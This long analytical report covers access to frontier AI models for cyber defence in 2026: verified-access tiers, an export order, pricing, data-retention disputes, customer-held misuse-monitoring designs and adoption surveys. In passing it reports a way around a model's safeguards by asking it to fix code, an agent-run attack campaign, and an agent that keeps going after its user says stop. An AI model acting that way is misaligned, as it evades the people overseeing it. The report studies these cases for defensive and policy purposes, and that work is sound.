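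Red Team Access requires more, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. An in-house team must prove that it has an established security programme. A recognised certificate or a year-old paid bug bounty is sufficient proof. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A firm with neither must be at least a year old and have at least two certified testers.

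Approval takes too long for an emergency, so incident response teams have to apply in advance. Hugging Face analysed its intrusion with AI in hours, but even the fastest tier has a two-day target for approval. An administrator on an enterprise plan must then assign the access to the right people, and customers who use Mythos through a cloud company wait about another five business days. Teams must also stay within a limit on how many people have access. In the two upper tiers, every administrator of an organisation's API account counts towards that limit, and exceeding it suspends access in all of the account's workspaces.

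### Firms that buy security from someone else

Many small organisations have no security team and hire an outside company. Both providers restrict what such a company can do with verified access.

Anthropic approves only internal use by default and requires separate approval for each service or product. In a managed service, the security company's staff run the model and give the client finished work, such as a report or patched code. The client never sees the model's raw output. This could suit the water utility with one IT manager. Anthropic was accepting applications for such services in early October. By December it had also opened applications for "constrained" products, which are tools that clients can use without directing the model, such as a scanner. It does not yet accept products that let clients write their own prompts.

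Anthropic's exemption only partly resolves the conflict with zero data retention (ZDR). It allows verified access with ZDR for internal use only, and constrained products must retain data. A large bank with its own security team can now have both, but a credit union that can't do the work itself and buys a scanner from a supplier may have to let Anthropic hold data about its security weaknesses.

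OpenAI's verified access programme, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber and now called Daybreak, is stricter about customer access. Its rules as of 30 November forbid resale, embedding Daybreak in a product, and any use by outside customers. They permit work on systems the user doesn't own if the owner has explicitly authorised it. A consultant can therefore probably use Daybreak to test a client's network, but can't let the client use it. OpenAI refers companies that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme.

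### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Blue, which covers tasks such as malware analysis and incident response. Only approved organisations can get Red, which covers authorised attacks and vulnerability research. Applicants must give extra identification and describe their professional use, according to *Request Daybreak Access*, and buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

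Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and some older models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship. Relaxed safeguards on Astra require Red, which is available only to organisations. An independent researcher with Blue who wants help with malware must therefore choose between an older model that refuses less and the newest one with its standard safeguards. Anthropic's lowest tier has no such gap. Daybreak covers only GPT-5.6 models when used through Amazon Bedrock.

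Daybreak causes fewer data-retention problems than Anthropic's programme did. OpenAI approves zero data retention (ZDR) and Daybreak separately, so a customer can have both. The exception is GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that requires its own approval in addition to Red. Before using it with ZDR, a project must set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's version of customer-held logs.

Approval has no effect until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects. In OpenAI's Codex app, the user must then turn on a switch that is off by default. Some of the refusals that approved defenders complain about may occur only because someone missed one of these steps.

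### When the US government closes access

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US order barring all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The order led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, and no contract protected customers from it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

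The order relied on export controls. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even when the release happens inside the United States. To comply, a bank would therefore need to know the nationality of every employee who used the model, even if it kept the model in the country. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to consider internal controls for this purpose.

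Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific reason for the order. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a program's code and fix its flaws. If so, the order was a response to work that defenders do every day. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. But the company had a commercial interest in this account, and the government had shared its evidence only verbally.

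Access returned in stages. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that in late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of government-approved organisations. Mitchell's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026) says these were US organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also covers foreign nationals within the United States. Axios noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department.

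Meanwhile, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). For a few days in late June, most defenders could not use the newest model from either Anthropic or OpenAI. That limit has also ended. By November, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol among its earlier mainstream models, with standard safeguards for users without special approval.

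Eighteen days without the model probably made little difference to the balance between attackers and defenders. At Commey's illustrative rate, fewer than 5% of sophisticated attackers who began with nothing would find a substitute in that time, and defenders still had the older models. The effect on planning may last longer, because companies that build their security work around one model now know they can lose it in an afternoon. That gives them a reason to keep a second supplier or a self-hosted model ready.

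### Exclusion by country

Access to the strongest models still varied by country after the export order ended. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and the company was working with the US government to admit others in the US and abroad. A French hospital could use Fable 5.1 on the day of its release, but not the version with safeguards designed for security work.

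The October rules replaced this with a judgement about each applicant. Anthropic considers, among other things, an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over access. A security company in a country whose government can demand its passwords is at a disadvantage even if its staff are honest. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

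The US government takes part directly in decisions on Specialized Access. A European grid operator whose red team needs that tier must therefore satisfy the US government as well as Anthropic. Anthropic expects few operators to need Specialized Access, since Defense Access suits most of them.

OpenAI lets approved customers store content in ten regions, but it can process requests within the region only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. An Australian agency could store its data in Australia, but its prompts might still be processed abroad. Outside the United States, customers need OpenAI's approval for special retention terms before they can choose a region. They also pay 10% more for eligible models released since March 2026.

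### What small firms pay

The last barrier is price. In late June, Axios reported in *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* that high token costs and changing access rules made it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the most advanced American models consistently.

Anthropic has since cut its price for cache reads by 75% with Fable 5.1, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Cache reads are repeat readings of the same text, which the provider bills at a lower rate than new text. An agent that searches a program for flaws makes many of them because it keeps rereading the same code. Anthropic left its other prices at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

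Suppose an agent reads 200,000 tokens of code, rereads it all 30 times and writes 60,000 tokens. The first reading costs $2 and the writing $3. The rereading used to cost $6 and now costs $1.50, so the total falls from $11 to $6.50, a saving of 41%. Anthropic puts the saving at about 25% for typical workloads and gives 45% as the upper end for this kind of work.

A thousand such runs cost $6,500. This is a serious expense for a volunteer project, but far less than the $50,000 it cost to have engineers check a thousand reports in the earlier example. Anthropic charges nothing to join its verification programme, but users of the free plan can't join. Users of Pro, the cheapest paid plan, must buy extra credits to use Mythos.

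Small firms may not need the most expensive model. Phil Venables, a former security chief of Google Cloud who now invests in start-ups, told Axios that most companies could find plenty of flaws with existing, cheaper ones. Aisle, which sells a system that combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found one. The comparison is loose, because Axios doesn't report how long each searched and Aisle has a product to sell. It still suggests that a well-built harness can make up for a weaker model. Buying or building a harness takes money and staff, though, and Morgan Adamski of the consulting firm PwC told Axios that many mid-sized companies lack the resources to keep up.

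The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Barrier | Who sets it | Whom it stops | Does it still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention for Mythos-class models | Anthropic | Organisations that can't let a provider hold their data | Yes by default; eligible enterprises can use ZDR or the EFS beta |
| Withdrawal of ZDR for a particular model | OpenAI | Customers who receive written notice | Yes, as a reserved right |
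| Retention as a condition of verified access | Anthropic | ZDR customers without an exemption, and makers of security products | Partly; exempt organisations can keep ZDR for internal work |
| Identity, security and staffing checks | Anthropic and OpenAI | Firms with weak security, and individuals who want the upper tiers | Yes; Anthropic's rules tighten on 15 December |
| Limits on serving customers | Anthropic and OpenAI | Security companies and the small firms that hire them | Partly; Anthropic approves some services and products, and OpenAI has a partner programme |
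| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | In practice, every customer | No; it ended on 30 June |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Everyone except vetted partners | No |
| Exclusion by country or legal environment | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Some foreign organisations | Partly; Anthropic judges each applicant |
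| Token prices | Anthropic and OpenAI | Small firms and volunteer projects | Yes, though Fable costs less to run than in June |

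## Monitoring for misuse without the provider keeping the data

Data retention is one barrier that providers can partly remove through engineering. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) let software search a customer's past prompts and answers for misuse without the provider's staff reading them. A bank that refused to let a provider keep its data for 30 days might accept this, but its lawyers would first ask who receives the alerts and how much of the arrangement the bank must take on trust.

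### Why one request is often not enough

A thief with a stolen API key sends requests from a genuine account, and Help Net Security points out that each one looks ordinary by itself. A pattern across many requests can still suggest theft. Suppose, hypothetically, that one account in 10,000 is in a thief's hands, and that a certain kind of request makes up 5% of an honest user's traffic but 20% of a thief's. A single request of this kind raises the chance of theft to only about one in 2,500. The chance is about 10% if 10 of an account's 50 requests are of this kind, and 99% if 20 of 100 are.

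This calculation assumes that requests are independent of each other, but real requests aren't, so a real system would need more traffic to reach the same confidence. Someone also has to check the alerts, because after 50 requests the system would flag nine honest users for every thief.

AI agents give providers another reason to look across sessions. Pogorelec cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. One agent handed attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An honest customer's agent can also misbehave, and OpenAI gives the example of one that carries on after its user tells it to stop.

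This doesn't prove that anyone has to store the prompts. The system in the example needs only a running count for each account, and Anthropic already keeps the results of its automated filters for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). But a count works only for patterns that someone thought of in advance. A system needs the text to notice that two harmless-looking conversations belong to one attack, or to search last week's traffic for a technique discovered today. This justifies keeping the text for a while, but Help Net Security notes that Anthropic never argued that detection requires 30 days specifically.

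### How Anthropic's system works

EFS adds a layer to the filters that check each request as it arrives. A copy of the prompt and answer goes to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Google's cloud. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps another copy, according to Pogorelec.

The customer can encrypt its copy with a customer-managed key. The provider's software then needs the customer's permission to decrypt the copy, and the customer can log each use of the key or withdraw permission.

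Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic. Anthropic says they look for stolen credentials and attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, among other things. When they find something, they produce a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect the report from storage or feed it into the software that gathers its other alerts. To find out what happened, the team opens the stored conversations itself.

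Anthropic runs the monitoring for customers of its own platform. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs it, and the data stays in that company's environment. A hospital that already keeps its records with Amazon therefore doesn't have to trust another company with them.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. A supplier could turn on one without the others, so a client whose supplier advertises EFS should ask which of the three it uses.

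Large companies shaped the design. Eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the biggest American banks set out who should hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers in all. Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers.

Kovacs (2026) reported the beta on 24 November in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. The first customers already had the system by then, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026).

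### How OpenAI's system works

OpenAI previewed PSP on 19 August. About a week earlier, Anthropic had admitted in a risk report that Axios quotes that its retention rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

PSP comes in two versions. One preserves ZDR and keeps the content on infrastructure the customer controls. In the other, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form. In the August announcement, OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys and that its staff would have no copy of them.

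In both versions, automated systems analyze related interactions together. If they find a problem, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can then act against the account without reading the content. The customer can appeal, and may choose to share the conversations as evidence.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported, citing Bloomberg, that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers. It also noted that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's central claim until the company published a white paper, which it had promised for September. By November, OpenAI's developer documentation cited an appendix to the white paper. The documentation also listed Private Safety Processing as an option for zero data retention customers and included a setup guide for it, but didn't give the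 number of users.

The table compares both systems with ordinary ZDR and Anthropic's 30-day rule. The PSP column describes the version that preserves ZDR.

| | Plain ZDR | 30-day retention | EFS with all options on | PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | Nowhere after processing, with exceptions | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Customer's cloud storage | Storage the customer controls |
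| Who holds the keys | No stored copy to lock | Provider; eligible customers can add their own key | Customer | Customer |
| What automated review reads | One request at a time | Up to 30 days of requests together | A rolling window of undisclosed length | Related interactions together |
| Where an alert goes | Provider | Provider | Customer | Customer, with category and severity to OpenAI |
| Who reads flagged content | Usually nobody at the provider | Approved reviewers at the provider | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |
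| Who can cut off access | Provider | Provider | Customer can revoke a stolen key; Anthropic's announcement doesn't give its own role | OpenAI, subject to appeal |

### Following one alert

Suppose a thief steals an API key from an engineer at an insurance company and uses it over a weekend to prepare an attack on another firm. No single request triggers the provider's filters. Under plain zero data retention (ZDR), the provider discards each conversation, so its staff can't later review them together. The insurer may not notice the misuse until it gets the bill.

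When Anthropic keeps data for 30 days, its systems connect the requests and flag them. An approved reviewer reads the conversations, and Anthropic can disable the key on Saturday night. But if the flagged material includes some of the engineer's own work, the reviewer, who is a stranger to the engineer, reads that too.

With EFS, a Safety Case reaches the insurer. If an analyst is on duty, they can look up the conversations, see that the engineer is on holiday and revoke the key. If the security team only works office hours, the thief may be able to use the key until Monday. PSP also alerts the insurer, but it tells OpenAI too that the account has produced a serious cyber alert, so OpenAI can suspend the account when no one at the insurer is on duty.

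Now suppose the requests came from the insurer's own security team, which was studying malware after a break-in. The monitoring could easily flag this work as an attack because it involves attack code. Under EFS, a colleague recognises the work and closes the case. Under PSP, OpenAI can't read the conversations to confirm they were innocent, so it must either trust the customer or risk suspending a defender during an incident.

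OpenAI's design is therefore better at stopping a thief quickly, while Anthropic's is better for defenders who trigger false alarms. How much this difference matters depends on how often the alarms are false, and neither company's announcement gives that rate.

### Customers who ignore their own alerts

EFS relies on the customer to act on its alerts. An insurer has good reason to stop a thief using its key, but a customer that was itself attacking others could ignore the alerts. An intruder who had taken over a company's cloud account might also be able to interfere with the alerts.

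Anthropic has some protection against this because it checks organisations before admitting them to EFS, and its filters still examine each request. It could also stop serving a customer whose monitoring had failed. On its own platform, Anthropic already rejects requests to Fable 5 from accounts whose settings don't meet the retention requirement, and a similar check could confirm that a customer's storage and key still work. That check wouldn't detect a customer who keeps the system running but never reads the results. To detect that, Anthropic would need to receive some signal, perhaps only a notice that a serious case had gone unanswered for two days.

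A large, regulated bank is unlikely to be an attacker. Small firms that Anthropic knows little about pose a greater risk, which gives the company a reason to limit EFS to large, well-known customers. Small defenders would then still be subject to ordinary data retention.

### What the provider still learns and keeps

In both designs, the provider promises to limit what its employees can see, but its computers still have access to prompts even when the customer holds the logs. The model has to read a prompt to answer it, and the monitoring software has to decrypt the stored copy to search it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also distinguishes between access by a provider's employees and access by its systems.

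OpenAI receives little information in each alert. With ten categories and four severity levels, for example, an alert would be one of 40 possibilities and carry less than six bits, compared with thousands for a page of text. But OpenAI also knows which account raised the alert and when, so a burst of serious cyber alerts from a hospital at three in the morning could suggest that the hospital was dealing with an intrusion, perhaps before it had told its regulator.

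Anthropic's documentation allows it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR. The passage, headed "Retention regardless of arrangement", doesn't exempt EFS. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise to keep no copy after the transfer. This matters more for security teams than for most customers, because conversations about malware are more likely to be flagged. A security team's contract should state whether Anthropic can keep flagged conversations under EFS.

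The legal exception in Private Retention, the version of PSP in which OpenAI stores the content, raises a similar question. If OpenAI's staff have no copy of the key, they would need either the customer's help or the automated systems that can already decrypt the content to comply with a legal demand. Under Private Retention, OpenAI may also keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, and the exception for suspected child sexual abuse images still applies.

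Stored logs can be demanded in a lawsuit or stolen, wherever they are kept. In 2025, during *The New York Times*' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never stored their data. An insurer that adopts customer-held logs creates a copy that plain ZDR doesn't require. Its opponents in a lawsuit could demand that copy, and an intruder who found it might learn about every unpatched flaw the security team had discussed. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that neither company had addressed whether a suit against the AI provider could reach logs on a customer's servers.

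Customers can check some of this themselves, because their storage records show when the monitoring software read a file and used the key. The records don't show what the software did with the text after decrypting it, or whether another copy was made before the file arrived. Neither company had published an independent audit when DeepLearning.AI compared the designs, which was before the EFS beta and OpenAI's white paper. A white paper can't show that the running system follows the design it describes.

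### What the customer must run and pay for

Storing logs costs little compared with running the model. The thousand runs in the earlier example of Fable's prices would cost $6,500 and produce about 25 gigabytes of logs, assuming four bytes per token and a full copy of every rereading. At a typical cloud price of a few cents per gigabyte a month, keeping those logs would cost about a dollar a month. Cloud companies also charge for reading, writing and moving data, but these charges are unlikely to make storage expensive by comparison.

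Staff cost far more. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes more than four full-time employees, even before allowing for holidays and illness. A large bank already has such a team, which can take on the extra alerts. A water utility with one IT manager can't provide that coverage, so a provider that investigates alerts itself may be a benefit rather than a barrier.

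EFS customers also lose features. Anthropic said in September that none of the EFS options would change the model's behaviour, prices or rate limits. But according to its documentation, customers on EFS with ZDR can't run agents on Anthropic's managed service or submit new batch jobs, which send many requests for later processing. On Mythos-class models, a customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs, which force answers into a fixed format that other programs can read. A security team that scans thousands of files in batches and feeds the findings into a tracking system would have to rebuild part of its harness.

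OpenAI likewise requires customers who combine ZDR with PSP to set up their own storage and meet further technical and operational requirements. ZDR's limits on features still apply.

### What confidential computing would add

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and while it is moving between computers. To search the data, a computer has to decrypt it into memory, where an administrator with enough access could read it. Confidential computing uses special hardware to prevent this. The processor keeps a program's memory encrypted with a key that stays inside the chip, so the people who operate the machine see only scrambled data.

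The customer also needs to know which program is running there. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a key that the chip's maker has certified. The customer releases its decryption key only if the fingerprint matches that of an approved version. This check is called remote attestation.

With EFS or PSP, a bank could use remote attestation to confirm that only the approved monitoring program can open its logs. If someone the bank trusts had inspected the program, the bank would also know that only the permitted alert leaves. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, argues that such technology gives stronger guarantees than policy alone and is easier to audit. But neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's September one mentions confidential computing, so customers can't assume that either system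 uses it.

Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the difficulties. Every update changes the program's fingerprint, so a provider that revised its detection rules weekly would need each customer, or an auditor acting for customers, to approve 52 versions a year. The provider would probably want to keep the rules secret from attackers, so most customers couldn't inspect the program themselves. If the program began to raise false alarms, the provider's engineers couldn't open the customer's data to find out why.

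The bank would still have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found ways around such protections. The model would also have to run on the protected hardware, because if only the monitoring program did, the bank's prompts would still pass through ordinary memory whenever the model answered them.

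## Surveys and company decisions on using AI for security

Customer-held logs help only if data terms are stopping defenders from using a model, and surveys offer little evidence of this. Most organisations in recent surveys already use some kind of AI for security, and they most often name a lack of skills as an obstacle. But the best-documented surveys predate the retention dispute, and none of the surveys below measures direct use of a frontier model. A few large companies that restricted Anthropic's models in 2026 provide better evidence about data terms, although only one reportedly restricted security work specifically.

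### What the 77% figure measures

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* reports that 77% of organisations have adopted AI for cybersecurity. The Forum ran the survey from 25 August to 1 October 2025 and kept 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives. It doesn't describe the sample as random, and people who answer a long questionnaire about security probably care more about it than most managers do. The partners of the Forum's cybersecurity centre include Fortinet, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products.

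The question was whether the organisation had implemented "any AI-enabled tools to fulfil its cybersecurity objectives". A company with a machine-learning spam filter, a technology much older than ChatGPT, could truthfully answer yes. The most common use was detecting phishing and other threats in email (52%), followed by responding to intrusions or anomalies (46%), automating security operations (43%), analysing users' behaviour (40%), and threat intelligence and prioritising risks (39%).

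The list of uses did not include finding flaws in code or writing patches, although frontier models made some of their most striking gains at these tasks in 2026. A team that used AI for this work could have ticked "other purposes", which only 8% chose. But respondents could pick at most three uses, so the true share for each may be higher.

A second question asked which hurdles the organisation faced in embracing AI for security. Respondents could choose as many as applied from five:

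- insufficient knowledge or skills (54%)
- the need for a person to validate the AI's responses before anyone acts on them (41%)
- uncertainty about risk (39%)
- insufficient funds and an unclear business case (about a third each)

The survey did not offer data terms, refusals or failed applications for access as options. A bank whose lawyers had rejected a provider's contract could at best have ticked "uncertainty about risk". The survey also closed eight months before Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect. Skills were the most common of the five hurdles listed in the autumn of 2025, at 54%, but the survey can't show that they matter more than data retention.

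The figure also does not measure how many organisations went without AI because they lacked skills. Only 23% of respondents had no AI tools. Even if all of them named a lack of skills as a hurdle, another 31% of all respondents must have named it while using AI. For most respondents who named it, a lack of skills may have limited what they could do with AI without stopping them from adopting it.

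A separate question about generative AI is more relevant to the retention dispute. When asked which security issue concerned them most, 34% of respondents chose leaks of personal data through generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. The share who chose attackers' growing abilities fell from 47% to 29%. Concern about leaks was rising well before June 2026, but it also covers employees who paste customer records into a chatbot, and a concerned company may still buy the product.

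### How the wording changes the answer

At least three things can count as using AI for security. A company may have an older machine-learning system that blocks suspicious emails. It may buy a security product that contains a language model, such as one that summarises alarms. Or its own engineers may use a frontier model directly, as Mozilla's did to find flaws in Firefox. A model provider's data terms apply directly to engineers who use the model, affect companies that buy a product only through the vendor, and have no effect on the email filter.

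Some organisations may not know which of these they have, because a small firm can start using AI without deciding to. The World Economic Forum notes that vendors often add AI to existing products through updates, which makes it harder for organisations with few resources to control its adoption.

In a July 2025 survey of 436 professionals by ISC2, a professional association for security workers, 30% said their teams had already integrated AI security tools into their operations (ISC2, 2025). The Forum's figure from about the same time was 77%. ISC2 defined the tools broadly, including AI-enabled products, generative AI and agents that act on their own. But integrating a tool into a team's operations is a stricter test than having implemented any tool at all, which probably explains part of the gap. ISC2 also surveyed working professionals, while the Forum's sample included many executives.

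Counting plans as adoption raises the figure further. Another 42% of ISC2's respondents were evaluating or testing AI tools, and including them would bring the total to 72%. ISSA, another professional association, and the research firm Omdia counted plans in a study published in June 2026, and found that 83% of organisations were using AI for security or planning to (Tarre, 2026, *AI adoption rises as cybersecurity staff feel squeezed*).

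| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, August to October 2025 | 804 executives and experts | Any AI-enabled tool for security | 77% |
| ISC2, published July 2025 | 436 security professionals | AI tools integrated into the team's operations | 30% |
| ISSA and Omdia, published June 2026 | Security professionals | Using AI or planning to | 83% |

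Repeated surveys show change better because their wording is more likely to stay the same. The SANS Institute, which sells security training, found that active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, according to WICPA's *Survey* (2026), an article from an American accountants' association. Over the same year, the share of practitioners who reported significant shortcomings in AI for detecting and responding to threats rose from 45% to 63%. This suggests that defenders may also hold back because the tools they have tried don't work well enough.

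In May 2026, after the release of Mythos Preview, ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 professionals about how AI was changing their work. All of them already used AI in their jobs, so the survey does not cover professionals who did not use it.

### Whether careful organisations adopt less

The argument that barriers favour attackers is most worrying if the most careful organisations are holding back. ISC2's breakdown by sector gives some evidence that they are. Only 21% of respondents in financial services and 16% in the public sector had integrated AI tools, compared with 38% in industrial companies and 36% in IT services. Banks and government agencies face more rules about data than most manufacturers do.

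These percentages are probably based on small numbers of respondents. If 50 of the 436 respondents worked in finance, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, and the true rate in finance could match the overall 30%. The survey also didn't establish why these sectors lagged. SecurityInformed, a trade site, attributed teams' hesitation partly to privacy concerns, but ISC2's own account of the results doesn't include that reason. Purchasing rules or budgets could also slow adoption at government agencies.

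In the Forum's survey, 83% of organisations that rated their own cyber resilience as high assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, compared with 39% of those that rated it as insufficient. The high-resilience group is also more likely to repeat the assessment (71% against 20%). A review takes time and sometimes ends in rejection, so it probably delays the adoption of any particular tool.

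Yet the same survey suggests that well-defended organisations use more AI overall. Companies with higher revenue reported higher adoption, while small companies, governments and non-profits lagged. Small organisations were also twice as likely as large ones to call their resilience insufficient. Money probably explains much of this, because it pays for both the tools and the staff who review and run them.

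ISC2's figures show a less consistent pattern by size. Adoption was 37% in organisations with more than 10,000 employees and 20% in those with fewer than 100, but it was also 20% in those with 500 to 2,499 and 33% in those with 100 to 499. Some of this variation is likely to be noise because each group had so few respondents. The clearest sign of reluctance came from the smallest organisations, which generally don't have the strictest lawyers. Among them, 23% had no plans even to evaluate AI tools, compared with 10% of all respondents.

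To find out whether caution itself reduces adoption, a survey would have to compare organisations of similar size and sector. It would also have to ask whether each had considered a frontier model for a security task, and whether it had rejected the model because of data terms, refusals, a failed application, price or a lack of staff. None of these surveys did so. The Forum came closest in interviews, where experts said that financial, regulatory or procedural barriers held some industries back.

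### What companies restricted in September 2026

Individual companies' decisions show concerns about data terms more clearly. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported several on 14 September, citing people familiar with the matter. Nvidia, Palantir, Booz Allen, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer requests for comment, according to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026).

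In the company decision that bears most directly on security, Booz Allen Hamilton, a large contractor to the US military and other agencies, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work, according to Reuters. *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户*, a Chinese financial news article by 李, describes the ban slightly differently, as covering the use of Fable for work that involves proprietary cybersecurity software.

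A ban that covers only the code of Booz Allen's own security products mainly protects trade secrets, though it also keeps the company from using Fable to look for flaws in that code. A ban that also covers defending clients' networks would take the model away from the people who respond to attacks.

Booz Allen and Nvidia both tied their restrictions directly to data retention, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Palantir Restrict Anthropic’s Fable Over Data Retention* (2026). A defence contractor could also have limited Claude because the Pentagon had banned it. A federal appeals court upheld that ban in late September, according to Deutscher's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban* (2026).

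The chipmaker Nvidia used Anthropic's Fable for open-source software and other less sensitive tasks, and its own Nemotron models for core business such as monitoring its supply chain. It therefore cannot be classed simply as using or refusing Anthropic's models. The reports do not single out security work. Nvidia was also a partner in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a stronger model for finding flaws.

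李 reports that Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, had been negotiating for a guarantee of zero data retention (ZDR) on every Anthropic model. After the June rule, Palantir stopped offering Fable through its platform and demanded a ZDR promise that Anthropic could never withdraw. Its customers could then no longer use Fable inside Palantir's software, even if their own lawyers found the terms acceptable.

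The table adds two other organisations that 李 describes.

| Organisation | What it restricted | What it still used | Did the limit cover security work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen | Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work | Unclear | Yes, but accounts of its scope differ |
| Nvidia | Fable for sensitive internal work | Fable for less sensitive tasks, and its own models | Not specifically |
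| Palantir | Fable as an option in its software | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with ZDR | Not specifically |
| A large US utility | A test of Fable on core power infrastructure | Anthropic's products in finance and human resources | Not specifically |
| Novo Nordisk, a drug company | Entering proprietary data into Claude | Claude for public and general material | Only by implication |

Most of these limits cover sensitive data in general, but they could affect security teams more than other staff, because unpatched flaws in a company's code and records of who logged in to its network are among its most sensitive data. Under Novo Nordisk's rule, an engineer could ask Claude to explain a published flaw but presumably couldn't give it the company's own code to check for that flaw.

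The reports don't show how much security anyone lost. Nvidia had its own models. Palantir had access to GPT-6 Astra under ZDR by mid-September, fourteen weeks after Anthropic's rule took effect, so in Commey's terms it found a substitute quickly, though few defenders have its money or connections. The defence company Northrop Grumman had long run open-source models on machines with no internet connection, so Anthropic's rule can't have caused that choice.

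### What the companies were afraid of

The companies' main fear was that AI companies would train models on their proprietary information, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Anthropic's and OpenAI's default enterprise terms rule this out, but both companies collect metadata, which is information about how customers use a service rather than the text of their prompts.

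Customers have some reason to want more detail about how OpenAI uses metadata. OpenAI says it uses the data only to understand how people use its services, Tom's Hardware reports. But according to 李, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company uses some of it to improve models, including one that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Customers fear that even data without names could reveal how their employees work.

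Customer-held logs will only partly satisfy a company that worries about metadata, because it would also want limits on what the provider learns from its use. Rob Gregory, the security chief of Optiv, told *Fortune* that the risk of a model training on business data was "unacceptable" (Forlini, 2026, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy, more companies look to open models*). Optiv advises other companies on security, so this view may influence their purchases as well as its own.

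Some of the loudest critics also sell alternatives. In July, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir both warned companies against relying on models from the frontier laboratories. By September, Microsoft was trying to win over OpenAI's business customers, and had offered at least one large company a system that would run entirely on private servers. Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to run their own models. Their concern may still be sincere, and Microsoft had limited its own employees' use of Fable in June. But these companies gain when others share it, and a reported threat to stop using a model also pressures its maker to change the terms.

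Forlini also quotes an unnamed adviser to companies who said that "the industry at large totally rejected" the retention rule. The decisions above don't support this. Nvidia kept using Fable for some work, and the utility and Novo Nordisk kept using other Anthropic products or Claude for ordinary material. The companies decided task by task, but all of them would answer "yes" to a survey that asks whether an organisation uses AI.

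### Who can bargain over the terms

Large customers got Anthropic to change its approach. The company consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, on EFS, its system of customer-held logs. It also consulted every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, according to Help Net Security. Wells Fargo said the design gave it exactly what it had asked for.

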